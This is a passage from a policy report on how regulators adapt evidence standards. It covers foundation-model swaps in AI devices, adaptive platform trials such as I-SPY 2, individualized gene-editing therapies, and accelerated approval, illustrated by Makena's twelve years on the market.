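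Those rules can allow a large technical change. Makers may alter a network's architecture if they justify each alteration, and Fibresolve added a second network. Replacing the model might also fit within the rules if the product has a narrow output. Suppose a program uses a foundation model only to decide whether a feeding tube is in the wrong place. The maker could run the old and new models on the same X-rays, compare their errors, and check the results for each type of patient and machine. The program has few possible answers, so a good test can cover most of what matters.

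Even then, the maker would have to describe a model that may not exist when it writes the plan. "We will switch to a better model" is not specific enough. The plan would have to limit what the new model could do in the product and set demanding tests for it. The maker must also keep its test cases out of the training data, which is hard to guarantee if another company trained the model on data it does not disclose. New, private test cases would be safer than old ones that may have circulated. The supplier might also change its model without warning, an issue covered in the FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI.

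A plan is a poor fit for a product that writes free text, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions. A new foundation model could give better answers on average but make a dangerous error that the old one never made, for instance about a rare drug interaction. Pass marks written in advance could not cover every such error, and the impact assessment would have to weigh risks that nobody had yet seen. Because the guidance requires changes to be specific and testable, replacing the model in such a product should normally require a new submission.

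## Trials fitted to the disease: a breast cancer platform trial and a therapy made for one child

A change control plan lets a device change after the FDA has authorized it. With drugs, the agency mostly adapts earlier, when it decides what evidence to accept for approval. The law requires proof that every new drug works, but it doesn't set how many patients a trial must include. It also lets the FDA decide for each disease what researchers should compare a drug with and what they should measure.

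### How the evidence varies by disease

A pivotal trial is one that the FDA relies on to approve a drug. In 2014, Nicholas Downing of Yale University and colleagues examined the pivotal trials behind all 188 new drugs that the agency approved from 2005 to 2012. The typical approved use had two pivotal trials with 760 patients between them, but more than a third of the uses had only one trial.

McCarthy reports in *Quality of evidence behind FDA approvals varies widely* that most cancer drugs needed only one trial for FDA approval, whereas drugs for heart disease, diabetes and psychiatric conditions often had at least three. Researchers assigned patients to treatments at random in 47 percent of the cancer trials and 95 percent of the others. Only 27 percent of the cancer trials were double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor researchers knew who was getting the drug, compared with 87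 percent of the rest.

Some of this is justified. Tumors rarely shrink on their own, so if many shrink in patients who all take a drug, the drug is probably responsible. Depression often lifts without treatment, and people who expect to feel better tend to report that they do, so an antidepressant trial without a placebo group would prove little. The number of future patients matters too. An expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* argues that for diabetes or high cholesterol, which affect very large populations, even one large, well-run trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks.

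Later studies found similar contrasts. Sayed, Ezzelarab and Huy (2026), in *Expedited pathway portfolios, trial complexity, and FDA approval timelines*, compared cancer drugs with drugs for neurological diseases. Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, compared drugs with orphan status, which the FDA grants mainly for rare diseases, with other drugs. The two comparisons overlap because many cancers are rare.

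| Pivotal trials | Cancer, 2015–2024 | Neurology, 2015–2024 | Orphan drugs, 2015–2017 | Other drugs, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | 75.4% | 97.5% | 52.4% | 92.1% |
| Blinded (double-blind in the last two columns) | 24.6% | 94.9% | 39.7% | 76.8% |
| No comparison group | 26.1% | 2.5% | 47.6% | 7.9% |
| Median number of patients | 329 | 427 | 129 | 543 |

Cancer and neurology trials were similar in size, so they differed mainly in design. The FDA also reviewed cancer drugs faster, in a median of 234 days compared with 362 for neurology drugs. But it took a little over seven years in both fields to get from the start of clinical development to approval.

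Trials for the rarest diseases can be very small. *Meeting the Therapeutic Challenges of Emergent and Rare Invasive Fungal Diseases* cites a review of rare-cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2011. Only a third of the trials were randomized, and 63 percent of the approvals rested on a single trial, with a median of 54 patients. According to *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, the pivotal trials for drugs approved in 2020 ranged from 19 to 2,230 people.

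The share of approved uses backed by at least two pivotal trials fell from 81 percent in 1995–1997 to 53 percent in 2015–2017, according to Zhang and colleagues. Part of the explanation is that the share going through special programs for serious diseases, such as priority review or accelerated approval, rose from 35 to 64 percent. The evidence within those programs got weaker, as trials without a comparison group rose from 19 to 33 percent, while almost all trials outside them were randomized in both periods. But the typical pivotal trial also grew from 277 patients to 467 and from 11 weeks to 24.

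Companies still cannot choose whatever evidence suits them. McCarthy also describes an FDA staff study of 301 applications for new drugs from 2000 to 2012. The agency approved half on the first attempt and nearly three quarters eventually. Reasons for the initial refusals included measures that did not reflect a meaningful benefit to patients and results that differed between trials or hospitals.

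Doctors see the same words, "FDA approved", whether a drug was tested in 54 people or in thousands. Downing and colleagues suggested that the agency grade the evidence behind each approval. This would be inexpensive, and it would let the FDA stay flexible while showing doctors how strong the evidence is for each drug.

### I-SPY 2: many drugs in one trial

Even within one disease, an average result can hide the patients whom a drug helps most. Huber and Klein (2018), in *Drug-Approval Clinical Trials in the Age of Precision Medicine*, cite the lung cancer drug Iressa. Follow-up trials failed to show that it extended average survival, and it left the US market in 2005. But some patients did very well on it, and doctors suspected that mutations in the EGFR gene were the reason. In 2015 the FDA approved the drug for patients with those mutations. Huber and Klein argue that trials designed to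 look for such differences among patients could have avoided the ten-year delay.

But if researchers divide patients into enough groups after a trial, a useless drug will seem to work in one of them by luck. So they have to define the groups and the rules for judging them before the results come in.

I-SPY 2 is a well-known trial built on this principle. The surgeon Laura Esserman and the statistician Donald Berry led its development, and it began enrolling patients in 2010. It is a phase II trial for people with breast tumors of at least 2.5 centimeters that are likely to return after treatment. Patients receive drugs for about half a year before surgery. A pathologist then examines the removed tissue, and if no invasive cancer remains in the breast or lymph nodes, the patient has had a "pathologic complete response". Researchers can count these responses years before they could compare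 survival, although a higher response rate does not guarantee that patients live longer.

The trial works in four steps:

1. *Sorting the tumors.* Laboratory tests show whether a tumor has hormone receptors, whether it has too much of a protein called HER2, and how active a set of 70 genes is. The combinations give eight subtypes. The investigators group these into ten "signatures" that a later trial might target, such as triple-negative cancer, which lacks both kinds of hormone receptor and excess HER2.
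2. *Sharing a control group.* About one patient in five receives only standard treatment. The others also receive one of several experimental drugs, and the investigators compare each drug with the same control group. Four separate trials with 60 patients in each group would need 480 people. One trial with four drug groups and a shared control group would need 300.
3. *Shifting the randomization.* A statistical model estimates how likely each drug is to beat standard treatment in each subtype. It uses results from surgery, plus MRI scans of patients who are still being treated. A new patient is more likely to get a drug that has done well against tumors like hers, but chance still decides.
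4. *Leaving the trial.* The model repeatedly predicts whether a drug would succeed in a new randomized trial with 300 patients of a given signature. If the predicted chance reaches 85 percent for any signature, the drug "graduates". If it falls below 10 percent for every signature, the investigators drop the drug. No drug group takes more than 120 patients.

New drugs replace those that leave, so the trial can go on indefinitely. Researchers call this a platform trial.

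The predicted chance of success in step 4 is the chance that a future trial of 300 people would succeed, not the chance that the drug works. A drug slightly better than standard treatment might still fail because the trial is too small to detect the difference. The model therefore calculates how often the trial would succeed for each plausible size of benefit, then averages the results, weighting each by how likely that size is. In a simplified example with only two possibilities, the results so far might give an 80 percent chance that the benefit is large and a 20 percent chance that it is small. If the future trial would detect a large benefit 99 percent of the time and a small one 30 percent of the time, the predicted chance of success is 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.30, or about 85 percent, which is just enough for the drug to graduate.

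### How veliparib graduated and then failed

One of the first graduates was a combination of veliparib, which blocks an enzyme that cancer cells use to repair their DNA, and carboplatin, an older chemotherapy drug. Hope Rugo and colleagues reported the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2016. The trial assigned 72 patients to the combination and 44 to the control group over the same period.

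In triple-negative cancer, the estimated rate of complete response was 51 percent with the combination and 26 percent without it. In cancers with hormone receptors but no excess HER2, the combination showed no sign of helping, with rates of 14 percent with it and 19 percent without. The combination graduated for triple-negative cancer alone, with an 88 percent predicted chance of success. A conventional trial that looked only at the average of both groups would have made the drugs seem mildly useful for everyone.

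The groups were small, so the estimates were rough. The true response rate in triple-negative cancer could plausibly have been anywhere from 36 to 66 percent with the combination, and from 9 to 43 percent in the control group. Graduation means that a drug deserves a larger trial, which would still have to show that it works.

The larger trial, BrighTNess, gave 634 patients with triple-negative cancer one of three treatments before the final part of their chemotherapy. Sibylle Loibl and colleagues published the results in The Lancet Oncology in 2018:

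| Treatment | Complete response |
|---|---|
| Paclitaxel (standard chemotherapy) | 31% |
| Paclitaxel and carboplatin | 58% |
| Paclitaxel, carboplatin and veliparib | 53% |

I-SPY 2 had correctly predicted that the combination of veliparib and carboplatin would beat standard treatment. But veliparib, the new drug, added nothing to the benefit of carboplatin. I-SPY 2 could not have shown this because it had no group that received carboplatin without veliparib. A conventional trial with the same two groups would have had the same limitation, so the adaptive rules did not cause it.

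Other graduates of I-SPY 2 did better. Pembrolizumab, which helps the immune system attack tumors, went on to succeed in a phase III trial, and the FDA approved it for high-risk, early triple-negative breast cancer in 2021.

### The price of looking early

Researchers in an ordinary trial analyze the results once and, by convention, accept a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference when the treatments are equally good. If they check the results several times and stop as soon as the difference looks significant, the risk rises, because each check is another chance for a random difference to appear significant. With five equally spaced checks, each at the 5 percent level, the overall risk is about 14 percent. The drug looks better than the control treatment in about half of those errors and worse in the rest.

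The risk would be 23 percent if each look used new patients, as in the earlier example of a company that tests five versions of its software. It is lower here because each later look includes the patients from earlier ones. A company that looked ten times would still face a risk of about 19 percent.

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians have worked out several sets of thresholds that keep the overall risk at 5 percent. With five looks, two common choices are:

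| Look | Equal thresholds (Pocock) | Rising thresholds (O'Brien–Fleming) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The rising thresholds make it almost impossible to stop at the first look without an overwhelming result, but leave the final test close to the usual 5 percent. The equal thresholds make it easier to stop early but harder to pass the final test. Either choice is valid if the researchers make it before seeing any data. If they could choose afterwards, they would pick whichever one their drug had passed, and the trial would no longer limit the risk of a false positive to 5 percent.

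Stopping early also tends to exaggerate a drug's benefit. A trial is most likely to stop when chance has pushed the results up, so the estimated benefit often shrinks as more results arrive. Neratinib, another I-SPY 2 drug, graduated for a type of HER2-positive cancer when its predicted chance of success passed the 85 percent threshold. Once all the enrolled patients had finished treatment, that chance was 79 percent.

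Shifting the randomization creates a different problem if patients change over time. For example, a trial might test a drug that has no effect. Among the first 100 patients, half receive the drug, and 20 percent of each group recover. By luck the drug looks promising, so the trial gives it to 80 of the next 100. Those patients happen to be healthier, and 40 percent of them recover whatever they take. In total, 42 of the 130 patients on the drug have recovered, or 32 percent, compared with 18 of the 70 in the control group, or 26 percent. The drug seems better because a larger share of its patients joined late. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to compare patients who joined at about the same time, or adjust for the date.

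Unequal groups also give less precise answers. A trial that splits 100 patients into groups of 80 and 20 is about as precise as one that splits 64 patients equally. That loss of precision may be worthwhile in I-SPY 2, where patients not assigned to one drug help to test another. In a simple trial of one drug against a placebo, equal groups usually produce an answer sooner, which benefits people who get the disease later.

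A design as complicated as I-SPY 2 has no simple formula for the risk of error, so statisticians simulate thousands of trials in advance. They include many in which none of the drugs work, and count how often a useless drug would graduate. They then adjust the rules until the error rate is acceptable. The estimated rate is reliable only if the real trial follows the rules they simulated.

### Guidance on adaptive and Bayesian trials

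The FDA has encouraged adaptive trials since 2004. The newest international guideline on them is E20, from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules. The council released a draft in June 2025, and the FDA put it out for American comment that September (PolicyRisk, *FDA Guides Flexible Drug Trial Designs for Efficiency*, 2025).

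The E20 draft defines an adaptive design as one whose changes are planned in advance, so a trial that researchers alter on impulse does not qualify. The draft covers stopping early, changing the number of patients, choosing which treatments or patient groups to continue with, and adjusting randomization. Sponsors have to explain why the trial needs to adapt, limit the risk of false conclusions, and produce reliable estimates of the benefit. They must also keep interim results from people who could influence the trial, because doctors who knew that a drug was doing better, for example, might enroll different patients.

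In January 2026, the FDA followed with draft guidance on Bayesian trials (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, *Designing persuasive experiments*, 2026). The European Medicines Agency plans to publish a draft paper on its own position by 2027. Bayesian researchers begin with a "prior", an estimate of how likely each possible effect is, and update it as results arrive. This lets them directly calculate the probability that the drug works. The prior can include earlier evidence, such as results in adults when the trial is in children. I-SPY 2 uses Bayesian methods for randomization and predictions. Adusumilli and Vemulapati also cite the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, for which the threshold was a 99.5 percent probability that the vaccine was more than 30 percent effective.

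Some Bayesians argue that repeated looks at the data need no correction, since a 99 percent probability means the same thing whenever someone calculates it. This is true if the prior is right, but the company usually proposes both the prior and the stopping rules, and it profits from approval even if the drug is poor.

Adusumilli and Vemulapati show that if companies could stop a trial whenever they liked, they would stop as soon as the evidence was just good enough for the regulator to approve the drug. They would never collect the further data that might have changed the regulator's decision. The public could then be worse off than with ordinary fixed trials, even though every approved drug had met the threshold.

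Under one proposal, the company would choose its trial design, and the regulator would approve it only if its expected benefit to society was at least as great as that of a conventional trial. In a simulation based on past clinical trials, this reduced the average number of patients by more than 48 percent for the same social benefit and saved nearly $6 million per trial. The proposal is attractive because the regulator needs no information about the company's costs or motives. However, it assumes that the regulator and the company agree on the prior, and the company would want to argue for an optimistic one.

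### A therapy for one infant

An adaptive trial design cannot help when only one person needs the treatment. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, a lack of an enzyme that the liver uses to remove ammonia. The body produces ammonia when it breaks down protein, and it can damage the brain. About half of babies with the severe disease die in early infancy, and survivors usually need a liver transplant.

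A team led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and Kiran Musunuru at the University of Pennsylvania made a therapy to correct one wrong letter in KJ's DNA. A tiny fatty particle carries two pieces of RNA to the liver. One has instructions for making a base editor, a protein that can change one DNA letter into another. The other, the guide RNA, leads the editor to the right place. The team tested the therapy in cells and animals, and the FDA allowed its use about a week after receiving the application. KJ had his first infusion at about seven months of age.

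Musunuru and colleagues reported the result in the New England Journal of Medicine in May 2025. In the seven weeks after the first infusion, KJ could eat more protein, and his doctors halved the dose of a drug that removes excess nitrogen. He also got through viral illnesses, which can cause dangerous rises in ammonia. He had no serious side effects.

These are encouraging signs but not proof of a cure. KJ's doctors controlled both his diet and his medicine, and they knew he had received the therapy. A liver biopsy was too risky, so they could not measure how many cells the therapy had corrected. The main reason to believe it worked is that babies with this form of the disease do not normally start to tolerate more protein on less medicine.

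### What replaces the control group

Prasad and Makary proposed a general route for such therapies in November 2025, calling it the "plausible mechanism" pathway. The FDA published draft guidance on February 23, 2026, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) reports. It is for severely debilitating or life-threatening diseases with a known genetic cause, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Publishes Long-Awaited Draft Guidance on “Plausible Mechanism Framework”* (2026), and it concentrates on gene editing and on drugs made from RNA. The legal standard remains substantial evidence of effectiveness, but the evidence takes a different form:

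1. The developer identifies a specific genetic, cellular or molecular fault and shows that it causes the disease.
2. The therapy acts directly on that fault or on its immediate effects. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) lists this and the first requirement.
3. Researchers know from earlier patients how the disease develops without the therapy.
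4. Tests confirm that the therapy has reached and changed its target.
5. Patients improve, or at least stop getting worse when they otherwise would have.

The third requirement largely takes the place of a control group. Researchers compare patients' condition after treatment with their condition before it and with records of untreated patients. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) calls the change a "philosophical repositioning of evidentiary hierarchy", because biological reasoning takes over part of the randomized trial's role.

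How well this works depends on how predictable the disease is. If half of untreated babies die, one treated baby could easily survive by luck, but the chance of five in a row surviving without an effective therapy is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. With a milder disease that 90 percent of babies survive untreated, that chance is 59 percent, so five survivors in a row would be unremarkable.

The calculation is valid only if the treated and untreated babies are comparable. KJ, for example, was already seven months old when his treatment began. Many of the deaths in the historical records happened before that age, so his chance of survival was better than 50 percent even without the therapy. Researchers would have to compare him with untreated babies who had also reached seven months, and for a very rare disease they may find only a handful.

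The five babies must also be consecutive, because otherwise a developer could treat ten and report only the best five. Prasad and Makary suggested that the FDA would consider approval after a developer had succeeded with several consecutive patients, each treated with their own therapy. To enforce the requirement that patients be consecutive, the FDA needs a public register in which developers enter every patient before treatment.

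### What carries over to the next patient

A therapy that corrects KJ's mutation won't help a child with a different one, but much of it can be reused. The fatty particle and the base editor do not depend on the exact mutation, so the next therapy may need only a new guide RNA. If regulators treated every such change as a new drug, with its own trials and application, almost nobody could afford to develop these therapies.

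The FDA addressed this in two further drafts. In June 2026, it proposed letting developers of gene-editing therapies reuse earlier manufacturing, laboratory, animal and patient data. Developers must justify each reuse and get no general exemption from producing new data, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). AGG's *You Can't Call It Cheatin'* adds that a company applying for approval must submit the manufacturing details itself rather than refer to another company's files.

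The second draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), came out in October. Under it, a developer could describe a family of therapies in one application and add new versions later. This is the closest equivalent in drug regulation to the predetermined change control plan. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*, explains that the draft is for treatments that help different groups of patients with the same disease.

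Beam Therapeutics, a gene-editing company, expects a new version to need about 10 percent of the work of a full application, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026). Beam has an interest in the policy, and it made this forecast before the FDA had reviewed any new version under the draft.

Experience with pacemakers suggests when such shortcuts are reasonable. McCarthy describes a study by Benjamin Rome and colleagues, which found that from 1979 to 2012 the FDA approved 77 original implanted heart devices and 5,829 supplements, or applications to change an approved device. More than a third of the supplements altered the design or materials, and the agency rarely asked for new data from patients. This was often sensible, because a machine can bend a wire millions of times to reproduce years of wear in the body. But recalls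 of defective defibrillator wires showed that such tests can miss serious faults.

For gene editing, the equivalent question is whether laboratory tests can predict what a new guide RNA will do in a patient. The main danger is that the guide directs the editor to a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere, changing the wrong gene. Each guide has its own set of near matches, so the safety of one is weak evidence for the safety of the next. Another FDA draft, from April 2026, recommends standard methods for safety testing. Every new guide should go through such tests, however much other evidence the developer can reuse.

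### What could go wrong

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) warns that safety data may be limited when the FDA approves these therapies. This is unavoidable with so few patients. If ten patients receive a therapy and none suffers serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as 26 percent, because at that rate ten patients in a row would escape harm about one time in 20. And if each patient had a different guide RNA, the ten received slightly different products.

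In 2022, a 27-year-old man with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, died eight days after receiving a therapy made for him. It used a modified form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch on a gene. Angela Lek and colleagues concluded in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2023 that his immune system had reacted to the high dose of virus that carried the therapy. The mechanism was plausible, but he died before anyone could tell whether it worked. KJ's therapy used a fatty particle instead of a virus. Reusing parts with a good record can make the next therapy safer, but a hidden fault in a shared part would affect every patient who received it.

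A broader worry is that companies will apply the approach to diseases it does not suit. Faegre Drinker notes that the approach's concepts extend to other types of individualized therapy. The argument from mechanism is strong when one mutation causes a disease and the therapy corrects it. It is much weaker for a disease like Alzheimer's, which has many contributing factors and progresses differently between patients. Prasad and Makary themselves, in their article on the one-trial policy, list a contemporary control group, rather than a historical one, among the features that make a trial credible. The FDA should therefore keep the new route for diseases in which a randomized trial is impossible, not just slow or expensive.

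The policy is also set out in drafts that bind neither the agency nor companies. Both of its architects, Prasad and Makary, have since left or announced their departure. *Gene Therapy*, a collection of articles from the trade publication BioPharma Dive, includes one on Prasad's exit, and by August 2026 the FDA had an acting commissioner in Makary's place. The October draft suggests that the new leadership intends to continue the policy, but a company that starts work today cannot be sure what evidence the FDA will accept when it applies.

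Long-term monitoring matters more for gene editing than for most drugs. A patient who reacts badly to a pill can stop taking it, but doctors cannot easily reverse a change to DNA, and an edit to the wrong gene might take years to cause cancer. In their original proposal, Prasad and Makary asked developers to keep collecting data after approval on whether the benefit lasts, whether other genes have changed, and how treated children develop. For a child treated in infancy, that could mean decades of follow-up, and the company that made the therapy might not last that long.

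## Approval before full proof: Makena and the European adaptive pathways pilot

Developers of gene-editing therapies are not the first companies to win approval by promising evidence later. The FDA has accepted such promises since 1992 under a program called accelerated approval, so there is a long record of how well companies keep them. (The agency has recently asked whether AI devices could make a similar trade, with less certainty before sale and more monitoring afterwards.)

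### How accelerated approval works

Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. Normally a company must show that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive, or rely on a validated substitute measure. When a disease progresses slowly, measuring the benefit directly can take many years. Accelerated approval lets the company use a substitute measure that is not yet validated but is "reasonably likely" to predict the benefit. This measure may be a surrogate endpoint, such as the shrinking of a tumor on a scan, or an intermediate clinical endpoint, which is an effect on patients that can be measured earlier than death or lasting harm.

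FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) explains that the company must still prove the effect on the substitute to the ordinary legal standard. The extra uncertainty is whether the substitute predicts a benefit to patients. A cancer drug may reliably shrink tumors without helping anyone live longer. The company must therefore run a confirmatory trial, which generally measures the real benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval through an expedited procedure.

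### Makena's two trials

About one in ten births in the United States is premature, meaning it happens before 37 weeks of pregnancy. Makena, a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone, was meant to prevent this in women who had already had a premature baby. They received weekly injections from about the fourth month of pregnancy.

The evidence for approval came from a trial of 463 women at 19 American university hospitals between 1999 and 2002. The trial measured how many gave birth before 37 weeks, as a substitute for measuring the babies' health. Delaying birth usually helps a very premature baby, but the benefit is less clear near the end of pregnancy. Early labor might also be a response to something harmful in the womb, and prolonging the pregnancy could then make things worse.

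In 2006, the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that counting births before 37 weeks was not an adequate substitute for measuring babies' health. The agency turned Makena down twice. Then new research showed that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks also had more health problems than babies born at term, and the FDA accepted the 37-week measure. It approved Makena in February 2011 on condition that the maker complete a second trial.

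That trial had begun in 2009 and ended in 2018, with 1,708 women in nine countries. It had to show both fewer births before 35 weeks and fewer babies who died or had one of several serious complications. It showed neither:

| | First trial: Makena | First trial: placebo | Second trial: Makena | Second trial: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
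| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

In the first trial, Makena reduced the risk of birth before 37 weeks by 32 percent, with a plausible range of 16 to 46 percent. In the second, the risk was 6 percent higher with Makena, and the data ruled out a reduction of more than about 12 percent. The two ranges do not overlap, so either the drug worked differently in the two groups of women or something went wrong in one of the trials.

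There were reasons to doubt the first trial. The preterm birth rate in its placebo group was 55 percent, far above the 37 percent its designers had expected. More than a quarter of the women came from a single hospital. The trial's monitors had also ended enrollment early because the results looked good, and stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate a benefit.

Covis Pharma, which owned Makena by the end, argued that the women in the second trial were at lower risk, so that trial could not invalidate the first (BioSpace's *FDA Adcomm Votes 14-1 to Pull Covis’ Makena from the Market*). The placebo columns show that the risks did differ. But the FDA's drug center looked for a benefit among women at higher risk in both trials and found no consistent sign of one. Covis had defined one of its high-risk groups partly by how often women on placebo gave birth early at each hospital. Doctors cannot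 use that measure to choose patients, and it favors the drug because it picks out hospitals where the placebo group happened to do badly.

### Twelve years on the market

The FDA had expected approval to make the second trial harder to run. An American woman who joined it had a one in three chance of receiving a placebo, whereas her own doctor could prescribe Makena. Most of the 391 American participants enrolled before the approval. After that, recruitment depended on other countries, and 61 percent of the women in the trial eventually came from Russia and Ukraine. Covis could then argue that the trial provided little evidence about American patients.

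Withdrawal was slow too. In October 2019, all 16 of the FDA's advisers agreed that the trial had not confirmed a benefit. The drug center proposed withdrawal a year later, and the maker asked for a hearing. The FDA granted the request in August 2021, and the two sides then spent more than a year on documents, questions and the choice of advisers (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*). At the hearing in October 2022, even the maker, Covis, agreed that the trial had not verified the benefit to babies, and the advisers voted 14 to 1 in favor of removing the drug.

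FDA issued its final decision in April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal (Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*), and ended the approval of Makena and its generic versions the same day. Makena had been on the market for just over twelve years, including more than four after the end of the trial that found no benefit. Its possible side effects include blood clots and depression (Fortune (2023)), so women were taking a risk without a demonstrated benefit.

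Covis wanted to keep selling Makena to high-risk women while it ran another trial. The drug center replied that a third trial would take at least ten more years, and that few American women would accept a placebo while the drug was on sale. This was a strong argument for withdrawal, because keeping an approved product on the market can prevent the research needed to show whether it should be approved.

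Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that drug companies usually have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, since their future profits depend on getting new products approved. That incentive may have been weaker for Makena's owners. The drug had five in succession, and a company that buys an approved drug has more to lose from its withdrawal than from a delay.

### How often the later evidence arrives

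Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs, and their record is better than Makena's. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed all 166 cancer uses that the FDA approved this way from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 the results were:

| Outcome | Uses | Median time from accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 (61%) | 3.1 years |
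| Withdrawn | 30 (18%) | 3.8 years |
| Still waiting | 34 (20%) | |

Conversion does not necessarily mean that patients live longer. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the conversions showed longer survival. Thirty-five trials, including some of those 34, reported on quality of life, and 14 found an improvement. Many of the rest again relied on a substitute measure. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that this happened in more than half of accelerated approvals. A second trial of that kind can show that a drug delays tumor growth, but not that the delay helps patients live longer or better.

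Drugs that improved survival took a median of 2.2 years to convert, compared with 3.7 years for the others. Tibau and colleagues conclude that doctors and patients should treat a long delay as a warning. Delay is only a rough warning, because survival trials can end quickly when a cancer is aggressive and slowly when patients live for many years.

Naci and colleagues estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, received cancer drugs during the early access period for 90 uses approved from 2012 to 2020. About 17 percent took a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and 45 percent took one that was shown to prolong life. The patients gained an estimated 76,000 years of life in total, an average of five months each. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

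Three of the 90 uses, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gain. Each extra year of life cost about $26,000 in melanoma and $4.5 million in breast cancer. These figures are estimates. Medicare does not publish what each patient took a drug for, so the researchers inferred it from one private insurer's claims. When a prescription could have been for several uses, they assigned it to one that prolonged life, which probably overstates the program's benefit somewhat. Even so, the gains are large enough that many lives would have been lost without early approval, mostly among patients who took a few very good drugs that nobody could have identified with certainty in advance.

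Confirmatory trials are only some of the studies that companies must do after approval. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, examined the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 and found that companies had met 26 of their 85 postmarketing commitments (31 percent) by 2013. Before 2007, the FDA could only ask companies for written commitments to do such studies. A 2007 law let it require the studies and fine companies that failed to comply, according to Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*. The drugs approved in 2008 were among the first covered by these powers.

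Compliance may have improved since. Maximilian Siebert and colleagues looked at 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 and found 59 with postmarketing safety studies that the FDA had required or the company had promised at approval. Companies completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of these drugs and published most of the results, as RAPS's *Study* reports. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because it covers a narrower set of studies and counts drugs rather than commitments. Companies also have less to lose from a safety study than from a trial that could end a drug's approval.

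### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022, Congress revised accelerated approval in the same law that authorized change control plans for devices. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, or to start within a set time after approval.

Tibau and colleagues' data appear to support this rule. Drugs whose confirmatory trials had begun by the time of approval converted to regular approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. Some of that difference arises because the time is measured from approval, which gives trials already under way a head start. Makena would have met the new requirement, since its second trial began more than a year before approval, but that trial still took until 2018. It would be better to require the trial to have enrolled most of its patients before approval, at least when patients could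 otherwise get the drug from their own doctor.

Deadlines for confirmatory trials also matter. For cancer drugs approved on trials without a comparison group, the FDA has given 34 percent of confirmatory trials more than five years to finish, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. In China the share was 3 percent, although most Chinese review reports set no definite deadline.

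The reform also set out the steps for withdrawing an approval. The FDA must explain its proposal and offer the company a meeting and a written appeal. It must then take and answer public comments and, if the company asks, consult outside advisers (Troutman 2024). AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* notes that the law sets no time limits for these steps.

The first drug to go through the new procedure was Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The FDA approved it in February 2021 and withdrew the approval in February 2024. The withdrawal took seven months from proposal to final order, according to Citeline's *Oncopeptides’ Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures*, compared with 30 months for Makena. But the agency's cancer chief, Richard Pazdur, said it still took more than 60 meetings (Citeline's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process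 More Streamlined, Marks Says*).

Forced withdrawals are very rare. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, count three in the program's history: Avastin in 2011, Makena and Pepaxto. Avastin lost only its approval for breast cancer and stayed on sale for other cancers. In most failed cases the company gave up the approval once the FDA made its intentions clear, so the threat of forced withdrawal evidently works. A company that refuses can still gain months or years of sales.

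### Europe's adaptive pathways pilot

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, piloted a different approach to early approval called "adaptive pathways". A medicine would first go to the small group of patients most likely to benefit. The company would then collect more evidence, and regulators would widen or narrow the permitted use as results came in. This exposes fewer people to the drug while uncertainty is greatest, whereas accelerated approval can put a drug on sale at once for everyone with the disease.

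EMA opened a pilot in March 2014 and asked companies to submit medicines that they were already developing. Each proposal needed a plan for staged approval, a binding plan for later evidence, and a role for other parties, including patients and the bodies that advise health systems on whether a medicine is worth buying. RAPS gives the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Received | 62 |
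| Accepted for a first, short meeting | 20 |
| Selected for a detailed meeting | 18 |
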